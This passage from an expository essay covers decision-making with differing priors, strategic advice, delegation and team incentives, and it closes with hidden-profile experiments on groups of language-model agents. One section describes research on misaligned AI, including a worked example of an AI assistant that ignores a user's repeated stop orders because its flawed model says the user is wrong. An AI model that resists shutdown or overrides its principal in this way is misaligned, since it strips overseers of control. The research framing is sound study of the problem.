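Doubling the number of participants therefore quadruples this minimum, however much computing power they have. His protocols for reaching agreement also need more messages when there are more possible states, because the participants first have to construct a common prior.

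## What if they want the same outcomes but start from different beliefs?

A doctor and an assistant with different priors could share every test result and still disagree about the treatment. Varaiya points out that team theory cannot represent problems of this kind, because it gives the whole team a single probability distribution.

In an earlier example, the doctor and the assistant disagreed about the plan because the doctor thought illness A was more likely than the assistant did. Each outcome was worth the same to both, but they assigned the outcomes different probabilities and so ranked the plans differently. In such a case, there may be no joint plan that both consider best.

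### Different information and different priors

People who disagree only because they have seen different evidence are in a better position. By Aumann's theorem, they can't still disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge.

To see why, suppose it were common knowledge that the doctor puts the probability of illness A at 0.6 and the assistant puts it at 0.4. In all the cases their common knowledge leaves open, the doctor's probability is 0.6 whatever her blood test shows, so her average over those cases is also 0.6. The assistant's probability is 0.4 whatever his swab shows, so his average over the same cases is 0.4. The two averages would have to be equal if the doctor and the assistant shared a prior, but they can differ if their priors differ.

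Tsitsiklis and Athans (1984), in *Convergence and Asymptotic Agreement in Distributed Decision Problems*, studied agents who share a payoff and a prior but have different observations. The agents tell each other which decision they currently favour, and each reconsiders after hearing from another. Under suitable conditions on the payoff, their decisions converge if messages keep reaching everyone, directly or through others. This can happen even if the agents forget everything except their own last decision and the latest message. With normal distributions and quadratic payoffs, if each agent remembers its own observations, they end up with the decision they would have made by pooling them all.

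For example, suppose the doctor and the assistant must agree on one dose. The right change to the standard dose is an unknown number *x*, and they lose the square of any error in the change they choose. Both give *x* a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. Each has a reading equal to *x* plus an independent error, also with variance 1. The best change given one reading is half that reading, so if the readings are 2 and 4, the doctor favours 1 and the assistant favours 2. If they tell each other which change they favour, each can work out the other's reading, and both settle on (2 + 4)/3 = 2.

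Now suppose the assistant's prior has mean 1 instead, and they know each other's priors. The assistant at first favours (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. They still disagree once they know both readings and have nothing left to tell each other. The doctor wants 2 and the assistant wants (1 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2.33.

### When each corrects for the other

*An Equilibrium Theory for Multiperson Decision Making with Multiple Probabilistic Models* (Başar, 1985) studies two decision makers with quadratic payoffs who assign different probabilities to the same events. Even if they value every outcome alike, each maximizes a different expected payoff, so the team problem becomes a game between players with different objectives. In an ordinary team, the best joint plan is the same whether the members choose together or one chooses first and the other responds, but Başar points out that this is no longer true when their probabilities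 differ.

Suppose the doctor again sets a painkiller, *a*₁, and the assistant sets a sedative, *a*₂. Both drugs treat the same pain *x*, and the shared payoff is

2*x*(*a*₁ + *a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − *a*₁*a*₂.

The doctor and the assistant have no monitor. The doctor expects *x* to be 0, and the assistant expects it to be 1. The doctor's best response is *a*₁ = −0.5*a*₂, and the assistant's is *a*₂ = 1 − 0.5*a*₁.

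| How they choose | Painkiller | Sedative | Payoff the doctor expects | Payoff the assistant expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the same time | −0.67 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Doctor first | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Assistant first | −0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| By a binding compromise | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 1 |

When they choose at the same time, the doctor cuts the painkiller to make up for what she considers too much sedative, and the assistant raises the sedative to make up for what he considers too little painkiller. Both would prefer the compromise, but neither would keep to it alone.

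Başar calls an equilibrium *stable* if the players reach it by taking turns to respond to each other's latest rule, wherever they start. Each player needs to know only their own prior and the other's latest rule. The doctor and the assistant reach their equilibrium this way, although if they start from the standard doses, each response moves the two doses further apart. If the players' probabilities differ too much, a stable equilibrium may not exist, even in what would otherwise be a team problem.

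With normal distributions, the stable equilibria Başar found still consist of linear rules. But if one player chooses first and the two disagree about how much their observations vary, the first player's best rule is generally not linear.

### How evidence narrows the gap

In the problem with one dose, the doctor's prior has mean 0, the assistant's has mean 1, and both have a *precision* of 1. (Precision is one divided by the variance.) Suppose they both see evidence *s* with precision *t*. Each one's best action is then an average of their prior mean and the evidence, weighted by precision:

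doctor: *ts*/(1 + *t*)

assistant: (1 + *ts*)/(1 + *t*).

Their best actions differ by 1/(1 + *t*), where *t* is the precision of the evidence, whatever the evidence shows. The difference is 0.5 when the precision is 1 and 0.1 when it is 9.

Each of them expects the evidence to move the other toward their own view. The assistant expects the evidence to average 1, so he expects it to raise the doctor's dose to an average of 0.5 if its precision is 1, and 0.9 if its precision is 9. The doctor expects the evidence to average 0, so she expects it to lower the assistant's dose to an average of 0.5 or 0.1, respectively.

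Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) proved a general version of this result in *Information Validates the Prior*. Each person expects more informative evidence to bring the other's estimate, on average, closer to their own prior mean, so both expect to disagree less. The theorem requires that one person consider higher values relatively more likely than the other does, all the way up the scale, and that higher readings always point towards higher values.

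### Why an assistant might hide a reading

Two people who want different doses given the same evidence have something very like a conflict of interest. Suppose only the assistant sees a reading of −1, which has precision 1. If he shows it to the doctor, she will choose a dose of −0.5. He averages the reading with his own prior mean of 1 and concludes that the right dose is 0. If he says nothing and she suspects nothing, she will stay at 0. He can therefore get the dose he believes is best for the patient by keeping quiet, and for the same reason he would hide any reading between −2 and 0. If he could alter readings without her noticing, he would add 1 to each.

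In *Opinions as Incentives*, Che and Kartik (2009) worked out what happens when the doctor knows the assistant's prior and expects this. In their model, an adviser has to put effort into searching for evidence, and if he finds any, he can show it or hide it but can't fake it. If the assistant is silent, he may have found nothing or be hiding a low reading, so the doctor lowers the dose. If there is a 50 per cent chance that he has found something, she lowers it by about 0.15. He then hides readings between about −2.29 and −0.29.

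If all assistants were equally likely to find evidence, the doctor would do best with one who shared her prior, because he would hide nothing. But an assistant who disagrees with her has more reason to search. His expected gain from finding evidence and always showing it is

0.5 + [*μ*² − (*μ*/2)²] + [*a*² − 2*aμ*],

where *μ* is his prior mean and *a* is the dose the doctor chooses when he is silent.

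- The 0.5 is the benefit of knowing more about *x*, which any assistant would gain.
- The first bracket is the *persuasion* motive. He thinks the doctor's dose is wrong by *μ*, and expects evidence to halve the error. With *μ* = 1, this is worth 0.75.
- The second bracket is the motive to *avoid prejudice*. An assistant who finds nothing looks like one who is hiding something, and the doctor moves the dose even further from what he wants. With *a* = −0.15, evidence that prevents this is worth about 0.31.

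Being able to hide some readings adds another 0.03, for a total of 1.59. To see which assistant the doctor should prefer, suppose that finding evidence with probability *p* lowers the assistant's payoff by 1.6*p*², and that *p* can't be more than 80 per cent.

| | Assistant shares the doctor's prior | Assistant's prior mean is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| His gain from finding evidence | 0.50 | 1.59 |
| How often he finds it | 16% | 50% |
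| Doctor's expected gain from his advice | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Her gain if he found it 50% of the time | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The doctor loses 0.05 because the assistant who disagrees with her hides some of his findings, but she gains more than that from his extra effort.

Che and Kartik proved that, in their model, the principal is always better off with some adviser whose prior differs from hers than with one who shares it. When the difference is small, halving it cuts the persuasion motive to a quarter but cuts the loss from hidden evidence to about an eighth, so a small enough disagreement benefits the principal. This depends on the adviser believing that the evidence will support him. An adviser who shares the doctor's prior but likes higher doses doesn't expect to persuade her, so a slight difference in preferences may not help her.

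The result also depends on whose payoff includes the effort of searching. In Che and Kartik's model, that effort lowers only the adviser's payoff, so he and the principal don't share one payoff in the strict sense. If the doctor counted the assistant's effort as her own loss, her expected gain would be 0.04 from the assistant who shares her prior and −0.20 from the one who doesn't. In a strict team, an assistant who shares her prior already searches exactly as hard as she wants.

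Che and Kartik found that putting the adviser in charge can make him complacent. An assistant who sets the dose himself has nobody to persuade, so evidence is worth only 0.5 to him. It is worth 1.25 to him if the doctor decides and everyone can see what the assistant finds. When both sides can search and any evidence becomes public, the principal always does better by keeping the decision. This qualifies Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's influential 1997 argument that giving an agent authority makes him take more initiative.

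Che and Kartik offer a little evidence from the United States Supreme Court, where majority opinions tend to be longer when more judges dissent. Disagreement may make judges work harder to persuade, but they may also write more just because they have more objections to answer.

### Choosing which test to run

People can also influence what others learn by choosing the test. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work as hard as possible on a new project. The project's value to the bureaucrat's agency is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals his estimate of that value.

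| Value of the project | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat's estimate starts at 1.7 and the politician's at 1.1, so she expects a test that reveals the exact value to reduce his effort to 1.1 on average. But she can run a pilot that shows only whether the value is 1.5. If it is, his estimate falls to 1.5, and if it isn't, his estimate rises to 1.83. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it isn't, so she expects the pilot to raise his effort to 1.8 on average. She therefore expects the pilot to move his estimate away from hers. This doesn't contradict Kartik and colleagues' theorem, because neither result of the pilot points consistently towards higher values.

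The politician and the bureaucrat want different things. If the politician shared the bureaucrat's payoff, she would choose the test that reveals everything, because he would then do the right thing whatever the value turned out to be. But when only a partial test is available, different priors can cause trouble even if the payoff is shared. Suppose a doctor must choose a dose, and the right dose is 1, 1.5 or 2. Her assistant has the politician's prior and she has the bureaucrat's. Both lose the square of any error in the dose. A free, accurate test can show only whether the right dose is 1.5. The doctor expects the test to cut the loss from 0.11 to 0.08. The assistant expects it to raise the loss from 0.43 to 0.59, because he thinks it will probably lead her to choose 1.83 when the right dose is 1. He would prevent the test if he could. With a common prior, such a test could never lower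 a team's best expected payoff.

### Authority and learning from failure

Somebody often has to act before the evidence settles the matter. The economist Eric Van den Steen has studied authority among people who openly disagree about what will work. In his 2010 theory of the firm, employees whose pay depends heavily on results are less willing to follow orders they consider mistaken.

The assistant in the earlier example is in this position, because he expected 5.8 from always treating for A and 8.2 from always treating for B. If the doctor orders treatment A and he doesn't care about the result, he has no reason to disobey. If he fully shares her payoff, he expects to gain 2.4 by treating for B instead, so only a penalty larger than that will stop him.

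The political scientist Alexander Hirsch showed in 2016 that it can make sense for a principal to let an agent try a policy that she is sure is wrong. Suppose each month of the right treatment is worth 10 if the assistant carries it out carefully and 5 if he doesn't, and the wrong treatment is worth nothing. The doctor is sure that A is right, but the assistant believes in B and is careless with A. If she insists on A for a year and his opinion doesn't change, the total is 60. If she lets him try B for a month, he does his best and sees it fail. If that convinces him, he carries out A carefully for the other 11 months, and the total is 110. His effort makes the failure more persuasive, because he can't blame it on carelessness.

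### Can rational people have different priors?

Many economists follow the *Harsanyi doctrine*, which holds that rational people's beliefs should differ only because their information does. Stephen Morris (1995) questioned this, arguing that the usual standards of rationality don't require a common prior because they govern how people revise their beliefs, but not which beliefs they start from.

Alonso and Câmara suggest that people may hold different priors because no experiments or historical records exist that would bring them to agree. People may also appear to have different priors because they misjudge how much others know. For example, an assistant who trained in a city where illness A was rare has learned from that city's patients. If he describes them to the doctor, she can take them into account, and part of what looked like a difference in priors will disappear.

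Even when priors really differ, evidence can narrow the gap, as it did from 1 to 0.5 to 0.1. But both people in that example agreed on how reliable the evidence was. If the assistant trusts a meter that the doctor considers broken, more readings may not bring them together.

### Is hiding evidence benevolent or paternalistic?

An assistant who hides a reading of −1 believes that the patient will do better as a result. But he is overriding a judgement that the doctor would stand by even if she knew everything he knew, which makes his conduct paternalistic. Removing incompatible versions from a user's list is different, because a user who shares the agent's prior and understands the policy would expect to gain from it, and so could agree to it in advance. The doctor would not agree to let the assistant hide readings, because she expects it to lead to worse outcomes. We can't tell from the model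 whose prior is better, though records of earlier patients might show this.

Once the doctor expects the assistant to hide readings, hiding them lowers his expected payoff even by his own estimate. If he could bind himself to show everything, she would no longer lower the dose when he had nothing to show. If he still found evidence half the time, her expected payoff would rise by about 0.05 and his by about 0.14, each by their own estimate. But he would search less, and would find evidence only 39 per cent of the time. She would then gain about as much from his advice as she did when he hid readings, and his expected payoff would still be higher. The promise has to be binding, because if he has a reading of −1 and the doctor trusts his silence, he will again think the patient is better off if he doesn't show it to her.

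## How much is lost when the payoffs differ slightly?

An assistant who hides readings because he has a different prior behaves much like one who wants a higher dose. Few principals and agents have exactly the same payoff, so it matters whether the results about teams still roughly hold when the payoffs are only close. A small difference sometimes does almost no harm, but it can also do harm much larger than the difference itself.

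### What closeness guarantees

Suppose there is a shared payoff *u*, and each player's own payoff is within *k* of it whatever happens. When a player changes their rule, the change in their own payoff can differ from the change in *u* by at most 2*k*, because their payoff can be off by *k* before the change and by *k* after it. This has two consequences:

- In any equilibrium, nobody can raise *u* by more than 2*k* by changing only their own rule. A larger rise in *u* would also raise that player's own payoff, so they would already have made the change.
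- A team optimum is still an equilibrium if every change by a single player would lower *u* by more than 2*k*, because any such change would also lower that player's own payoff.

Neither of these keeps the players near the team optimum. In the hospital example, the old treatment is worth 7, the new one is worth 10, and a mismatch is worth 0. A player who switches unilaterally loses 10 if both were using the new treatment and 7 if both were using the old one, so the new treatment is still an equilibrium if *k* is less than 5, and the old one is if *k* is less than 3.5. Players with nearly the same payoff can therefore get stuck on the old treatment, just as a team can.

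Small differences can also cause large losses when there is only one equilibrium. In the earlier example, a painkiller and a sedative do more harm together, with *q* = 0.9. Suppose nobody observes anything, so both doses should stay at their standard levels. Suppose also that the doctor gets an extra 0.2 for each unit of painkiller, and the assistant loses an extra 0.2 for each unit of sedative. If the sedative dose didn't change, the doctor would raise the painkiller by only 0.1. But the assistant responds by lowering the sedative, which makes extra painkiller less harmful, so the doctor raises it again. They end up with the painkiller 1 unit above its standard dose and the sedative 1 unit below, and *u* has fallen by 0.2. Either could recover only 0.01 of this by changing one dose alone. If the drugs didn't interact, the total loss would be 0.02.

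### Players who adjust step by step

In some games, a tiny change in payoffs determines whether the players ever settle on a choice. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (Candogan, Ozdaglar and Parrilo, 2011) gives an example in which two players each choose A or B, and one player at a time switches if switching raises their own payoff. Both players settle on B if one of the payoffs is slightly above zero, but they cycle through all four combinations forever if it is slightly below zero.

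The researchers show that games close to a potential game are better behaved. A common-payoff game is a potential game whose potential is the shared payoff. They measure the distance between two games by *δ*, the largest difference in what a player would gain from the same change of action. If every payoff is within *k* of *u*, then *δ* is at most 2*k*. Candogan and colleagues proved that players who keep switching to better actions eventually reach a set of joint plans from which nobody could gain more than

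*δh*

by switching alone, where *h* is the number of joint plans, and that they never leave this set.

The proof uses loops, which are series of changes that end where they started. In a team, the gains and losses in *u* around a loop sum to zero. In a nearby game, each step can add at most *δ* to this sum. So if the players keep going round a loop in which every step benefits whoever takes it, no single gain can be larger than *δ* times the number of steps.

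With *k* = 0.1 and the hospital's four joint plans, the limit is 0.8. This is small compared with 7 or 10, so the doctor and the assistant will settle on one of the two treatments, though the limit doesn't determine which one. With the sixteen joint plans of the first example, with the two tests, the limit is 3.2, and with a million joint plans it is useless.

Occasional mistakes can help with that. Under *logit response*, players choose by the Boltzmann model, so they make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. Candogan and colleagues found that as mistakes become rarer, the players come to spend nearly all their time at joint plans whose potential is within 4*δ*(*h* − 1) of the maximum. In the hospital this bound is 2.4, which rules out the old treatment, because it is worth 3 less than the new one. But leaving the old treatment may take a long time, and it takes longer as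 mistakes become rarer. If a mistake that lowers the payoff by 7 happens about once in 1,100 decisions, and there is an even chance that the other player decides next, it takes about 2,200 decisions on average.

### An adviser who wants a slightly higher dose

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard model of advice from somebody with a slightly different payoff. In its simplest version, the right dose for a patient, *θ*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The assistant knows *θ* and sends the doctor a message, and the doctor then chooses a dose *a*. The doctor loses (*a* − *θ*)², while the assistant loses (*a* − *θ* − *b*)², so the assistant always wants a dose higher by *b*, the *bias*, than the doctor does.

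If the doctor believed whatever the assistant said, an assistant who knew that the right dose was 0.5 would say 0.5 + *b*. The rule about team optima doesn't protect honesty here, because a small exaggeration costs the doctor almost nothing, and certainly not more than 2*k*. So the assistant can't report the exact dose credibly, however small *b* is. He can still give a range:

1. Each message leads the doctor to choose some dose. The assistant sends the message whose dose is closest to *θ* + *b*, so the values of *θ* that lead to the same dose form an interval.
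2. The doctor learns only which interval contains *θ*, so she gives the dose in the middle of it.
3. At the boundary between two intervals, the assistant must be indifferent between their doses. The boundary plus *b* is therefore halfway between the two midpoints, which makes each interval 4*b* longer than the one below it.

If the shortest of *N* intervals has length *L*, their lengths add up to *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* has to be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if

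2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With *b* = 0.1, there can be at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.3 and from 0.3 to 1, and the doctor gives 0.15 or 0.65. The message "low" is more precise than the message "high" because an assistant who wants higher doses is more believable when he recommends a low one. With *b* = 0.01 there can be seven intervals. Once *b* reaches 0.25 there can be only one, so every equilibrium is babbling. (Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, including zero.)

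Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria have this form for a much wider class of payoffs. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in their proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

An interval of length *l* adds *l*³/12 to the doctor's expected loss. Adding up all *N* intervals gives

1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

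The first term is what the doctor would lose with *N* equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal. The total loss is about 0.0033 with *b* = 0.01 and seven intervals, and about 0.031 with *b* = 0.1 and two intervals. When *b* is small, the largest possible *N* is close to 1/√(2*b*), so each term is about *b*/6 and the total loss is about *b*/3.

As Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) note in *Noisy talk*, the assistant's expected loss is the doctor's plus *b*². The doctor's ignorance therefore hurts them both, and both prefer the equilibrium with the most informative messages. If the assistant could commit to telling the truth, he would lose only *b*².

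Blume and colleagues also found that a little noise in the messages can help both the doctor and the assistant. Suppose *b* is 0.1 and one message in 126 is replaced by a random one. The assistant can then use three intervals, from 0 to 0.04, from 0.04 to 0.32 and from 0.32 to 1. When the right dose is in the lowest interval, the assistant chooses at random among nearly all the possible messages, so a garbled message almost always looks like one sent from that interval. The doctor allows for the chance that such a message is an error and gives 0.1 instead of 0.02. The higher dose is closer to what the assistant wants, so he is more willing to admit that the right dose is low. The doctor's loss falls from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

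A mediator who sometimes changes the assistant's report before passing it on can produce a similar effect. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) compared such mediators with arbitrators, whose decisions both sides commit to obey. They found that the best mediators, unlike the best arbitrators, add noise, and that direct talk can match mediation only when the conflict is small.

### Letting the adviser decide

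The doctor can do much better by letting the assistant choose the dose. He will choose *θ* + *b*, so she loses *b*². Her loss is 0.0001 when *b* is 0.01, about a thirty-third of what she loses by listening to him and deciding herself.

The doctor loses little by delegating because the loss is nearly flat around the right dose, so an error of *b* causes a loss of only *b*². When the assistant only advises, his temptation to exaggerate makes his messages vague, and the doctor makes errors much larger than *b*. With *b* = 0.01, the longest of the seven intervals covers about a quarter of the range.

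The table also includes limited delegation, in which the assistant may choose any dose up to 1 − *b*. This cap is the best one for the doctor, and it reduces her loss to *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

| Bias *b* | Intervals | Talk | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
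| 0.2 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 |

Full delegation is better than talk whenever talk can convey anything. It becomes worse only when *b* is more than about 0.29, and the doctor then does better to give everybody 0.5. That threshold is the standard deviation of *θ*, so it would be ten times as high if the right dose could be anything from 0 to 10. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal should delegate to a better-informed agent unless their conflict is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. If the doctor caps the dose the assistant can choose, delegation is still better than giving everybody 0.5 until *b* reaches 0.5.

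The doctor has to let the assistant's decision stand. If *b* is 0.1 and he orders a dose of 0.6, she can infer that the right dose is 0.5 and will be tempted to reduce it. Once he expects her to do that, his order is only a message, and he can again credibly tell her only which interval the right dose falls in. Dessein found that a principal who keeps a right of veto usually does worse, except when the conflict is extreme. Dessein also found cases in which the principal does best by giving control to an intermediary.

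Delegation has another advantage over talk. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) points out that talk may leave a principal and an agent in an uninformative equilibrium, whereas delegation has only one equilibrium.

The doctor has no reason to overrule a slightly biased assistant if the available doses are far enough apart. Suppose the medicine comes only in steps of 0.1 and *b* is 0.04. The dose the assistant likes best is on average 0.04 too high for the doctor, but the next dose down would be on average 0.06 too low, so she follows his advice. Her expected loss is about 0.0024. If she could choose any dose, he could credibly tell her only which of four intervals the right dose lies in, and she would lose about 0.013. Having fewer choices makes her better off because it stops her from correcting for his bias.

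The table assumes that the doctor knows how likely each value of *θ* is. In *Delegation without Priors*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a principal who knows only the range of *θ* and wants to minimize the expected loss in the worst state. Among fixed rules, full delegation is best if *b* is at most 0.5, with a worst-case loss of *b*², and for a larger *b* she should always choose 0.5. She can do better by randomizing what the agent may do. The best rule always allows one low default action, forbids the actions just above it, and sometimes allows a range of higher ones with random limits. When *b* is 0.5, this lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. When *b* is 0.1, it lowers the loss by only about one part in 8,000, so a principal with a nearly aligned agent loses hardly anything by letting the agent decide.

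### When a small omission does great harm

These reassuring results depend on the payoffs staying close in every situation the agent can bring about. Two payoffs can be almost the same in ordinary situations but far apart in others, and an agent that tries hard to raise its own payoff may bring about one of those other situations.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a principal who cares about many features of the world and an agent whose payoff includes only some of them. All the features compete for the same limited resources. They found conditions under which an agent that keeps raising its own payoff will eventually push the principal's payoff below any given level.

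For example, suppose a patient's care has ten aspects, an assistant has ten hours to divide among them, and the doctor's payoff is the sum of the natural logarithms of the hours. An hour for each aspect gives her a payoff of 0. The assistant's payoff is the same, except that it leaves out the tenth aspect. If he leaves that aspect 36 seconds and splits the rest of its hour equally among the other nine, his payoff rises by about 0.94 and the doctor's falls to about −3.7. The less time he leaves, the lower her payoff gets. The two payoffs were nearly equal as long as every aspect received about an hour, so nobody would have noticed the omission, but no value of *k* covers everything the assistant could do.

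Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that the principal can do better if she keeps revising the agent's payoff as she sees the results. It also helps if the agent's payoff can depend on the whole state of the world, for instance by penalizing changes to features it would otherwise leave out.

An assistant may also share the human's goal but misunderstand what it involves. In the off-switch game, a robot that wants whatever the human wants has a reason to obey a shutdown order, because the order is evidence that the robot's action would do harm. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows that this reason can disappear if the programmers made a mistake in the robot's model of the human's payoff.

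In the example of the AI assistant with the diary, suppose a good change is worth 10 to the user, a bad one is worth −20, and the user makes the right decision 95 per cent of the time. If the assistant starts with a 20 per cent probability that the change is bad, it will raise this to 83 per cent when the user says stop, so it will obey. If somebody set the starting probability to 0.1 per cent by mistake, the same order raises it to only 1.9 per cent. The assistant then concludes that the user is probably wrong and that going ahead will gain the user 9.4 on average. If its model leaves out bad changes altogether, it will go ahead however many times the user says stop.

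Carey therefore argues for systems that would obey a shutdown order even if their model of human preferences were partly wrong. Such a system might need only one small, well-checked part of its program to work correctly.

### Paying people to act as a team

When an agent's payoff depends on pay, the principal can try to remove the difference between their payoffs by choosing the pay rule. Groves compared three such rules for a firm whose head uses information from unit managers to make decisions that affect several units.

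| Rule | What a manager gets | What the head has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Paid worker | A wage for doing the right thing, otherwise nothing | What every manager did and should have done |
| Profit sharing | A fixed sum plus a share of the firm's total profit | The total profit |
| Own profit | The unit's profit, plus what the head expects the other units to earn, minus a fixed charge | The managers' messages |

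The paid-worker rule is theoretically trivial and also unrealistic, because a head who knew what everyone should do would hardly need their information. Profit sharing turns the managers into a team, since each one's pay rises and falls with total profit. Groves assumes that people respond to even the smallest gain, so any positive share is enough. But profit sharing doesn't distinguish good managers from bad ones, because one manager's mistake lowers everyone's pay.

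Under the own-profit rule, a manager's pay depends on the messages the other managers send, but not on how well they carry out their decisions. Suppose a hospital has one spare nurse, who would be worth 5 to the first ward and 8 to the second. If each ward's manager cared only about that ward, both would exaggerate. Under Groves's rule, if the first manager reports 5, the nurse goes to the second ward and he receives the 8 she is worth there. If he reports 9, he gets the nurse but receives only the 5 she is worth to his own ward, so he does best to tell the truth.

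The fixed charge doesn't affect anybody's incentives, so the head can use it to recover the expected cost of these payments. Groves also shows that the payments can work like prices for the resources each unit receives, although different units may face different prices.

His theorem requires that the units affect one another only through the head's decision and that each manager's observations be independent of the others'. It establishes that acting as a team is an equilibrium, but doesn't rule out other equilibria.

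Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that team members, like the workers in Ui's example, put in too little effort when their effort is hidden and they must divide exactly what they produce. Suppose ten workers each choose an effort *e*, which adds *e* to the firm's output and costs the worker *e*²/2. If they shared one payoff, each would choose 1, and they would produce 10 at a cost of 5, for a total gain of 5. If they split the output equally but bear their own costs, each chooses 0.1, and the total gain is only 0.95.

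Holmström proved that no rule that always pays out exactly what the workers produce can make the efficient efforts an equilibrium. To choose the efficient effort, each worker has to receive all of any extra unit they produce, but the ten workers' shares of that unit can add up to only one unit.

They can avoid this by bringing in an outsider who takes the output and pays each worker its full value minus 9. Each worker then gains the full value of any extra effort, so they all choose an effort of 1. Each receives 10 − 9 = 1, and the outsider breaks even. But if one worker does nothing, output falls to 9, nobody gets paid, and the outsider keeps 9. That worker loses 1 in pay and saves 0.5 in effort, so the outsider could profit by offering one worker a bribe of just over 0.5 to do nothing.

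Holmström also considered group penalties. The workers could split the output equally if it reaches 10 and give it all away if it doesn't. If the other nine each choose 1, the tenth should too, because they would be paid nothing if they chose less. But the scheme requires the workers to give away the output after a shortfall, when they would all rather keep it. Everyone doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because a worker who reached the target alone would bear a cost of 50 for a payment of 1.

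## Do AI agents given one goal share what they know?

Groves and Holmström looked for pay rules that would make people act as a team. With AI agents, engineers usually just write the same goal into every agent's instructions. If the agents all adopted that goal and could communicate without time or effort, they would have no reason to keep useful facts from one another. But people working on a common task often fail to pool what they know, even when they have no reason to withhold it.

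### The hidden profile

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. In some groups, every member read all 16 facts about each candidate. In the others, each member read only some of the facts, but the group together had all of them. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. The table shows one version, leaving out the neutral facts.

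| Candidate | What each member read | What the group had in total |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 good points, 4 bad | 8 good points, 4 bad |
| B | 4 good points, 1 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |
| C | 1 good point, 1 bad | 4 good points, 4 bad |

When everybody had read everything, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A, compared with only 18 per cent of 38 groups when the facts were divided among members. In the version shown here, discussion made matters worse, raising the share of students who preferred B from 61 per cent to 75 per cent. Yet the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't.

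Stasser and Titus's explanation is that a fact has more chances to come up if more people know it. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact that all four know will come up 76 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. People also tend to argue for the candidate they already prefer.

Silence can even be an equilibrium. Suppose the members vote for whoever has the most good points minus bad ones. If one member reads out everything and the others say nothing, the listeners count four good points and four bad for A, and four good and two bad for B. They still choose B, so nobody can improve the decision by speaking up alone.

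The students may not have fully shared a payoff, since a third of those who read everything initially preferred B or C. To address this, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes rated each fact and paid people for choosing the best candidate. Their groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing, so differences in taste can't be the main problem.

Later studies found the same weakness. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 of them in 2012 and found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when everyone had all the facts, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that the same analysis found a correlation of 0.56 between the quality of a group's decision and how much of their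 unique information members pooled. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, an earlier analysis of 72 studies by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, found that structured discussion helped people share, but that teams shared less when their members' knowledge overlapped less, which is when sharing would help most.

Talking more may not be enough for a group to find the best option. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which 40 per cent of groups found it when they exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7 per cent of those that started with preferences. They also cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would miss the best option even if members shared every fact, because people favour facts that fit what they already prefer.

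### The same test with language models

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks for language models. In one, four agents choose one of three places to evacuate to. West City is across a bridge, East Town is through a tunnel, and North Hill has a driveway and some trails, but a mudslide has blocked the trails. One agent knows that the river's level is just below the bridge, and another that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire has stopped the truck. The agents can see that North Hill is the right choice only if they combine these facts.

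The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. Groups with divided facts chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time on average, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7 per cent of the time. The best groups, made up of copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1 per cent, 31 percentage points below a single copy with all the facts. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

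To find the cause, the researchers changed how the agents talked in 18 of the tasks. In a structured exchange, each agent spent two rounds giving one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summed up the evidence and voted. In another version, every agent had to start by revealing everything it knew.

| Model | Free discussion | Structured exchange | Everything revealed at the start |
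|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.7% | 80.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.3% | 72.7% | 98.2% |

These agents could use the facts once they had them, so they failed mainly at communicating. They often agreed on an answer before they had shared the important facts.

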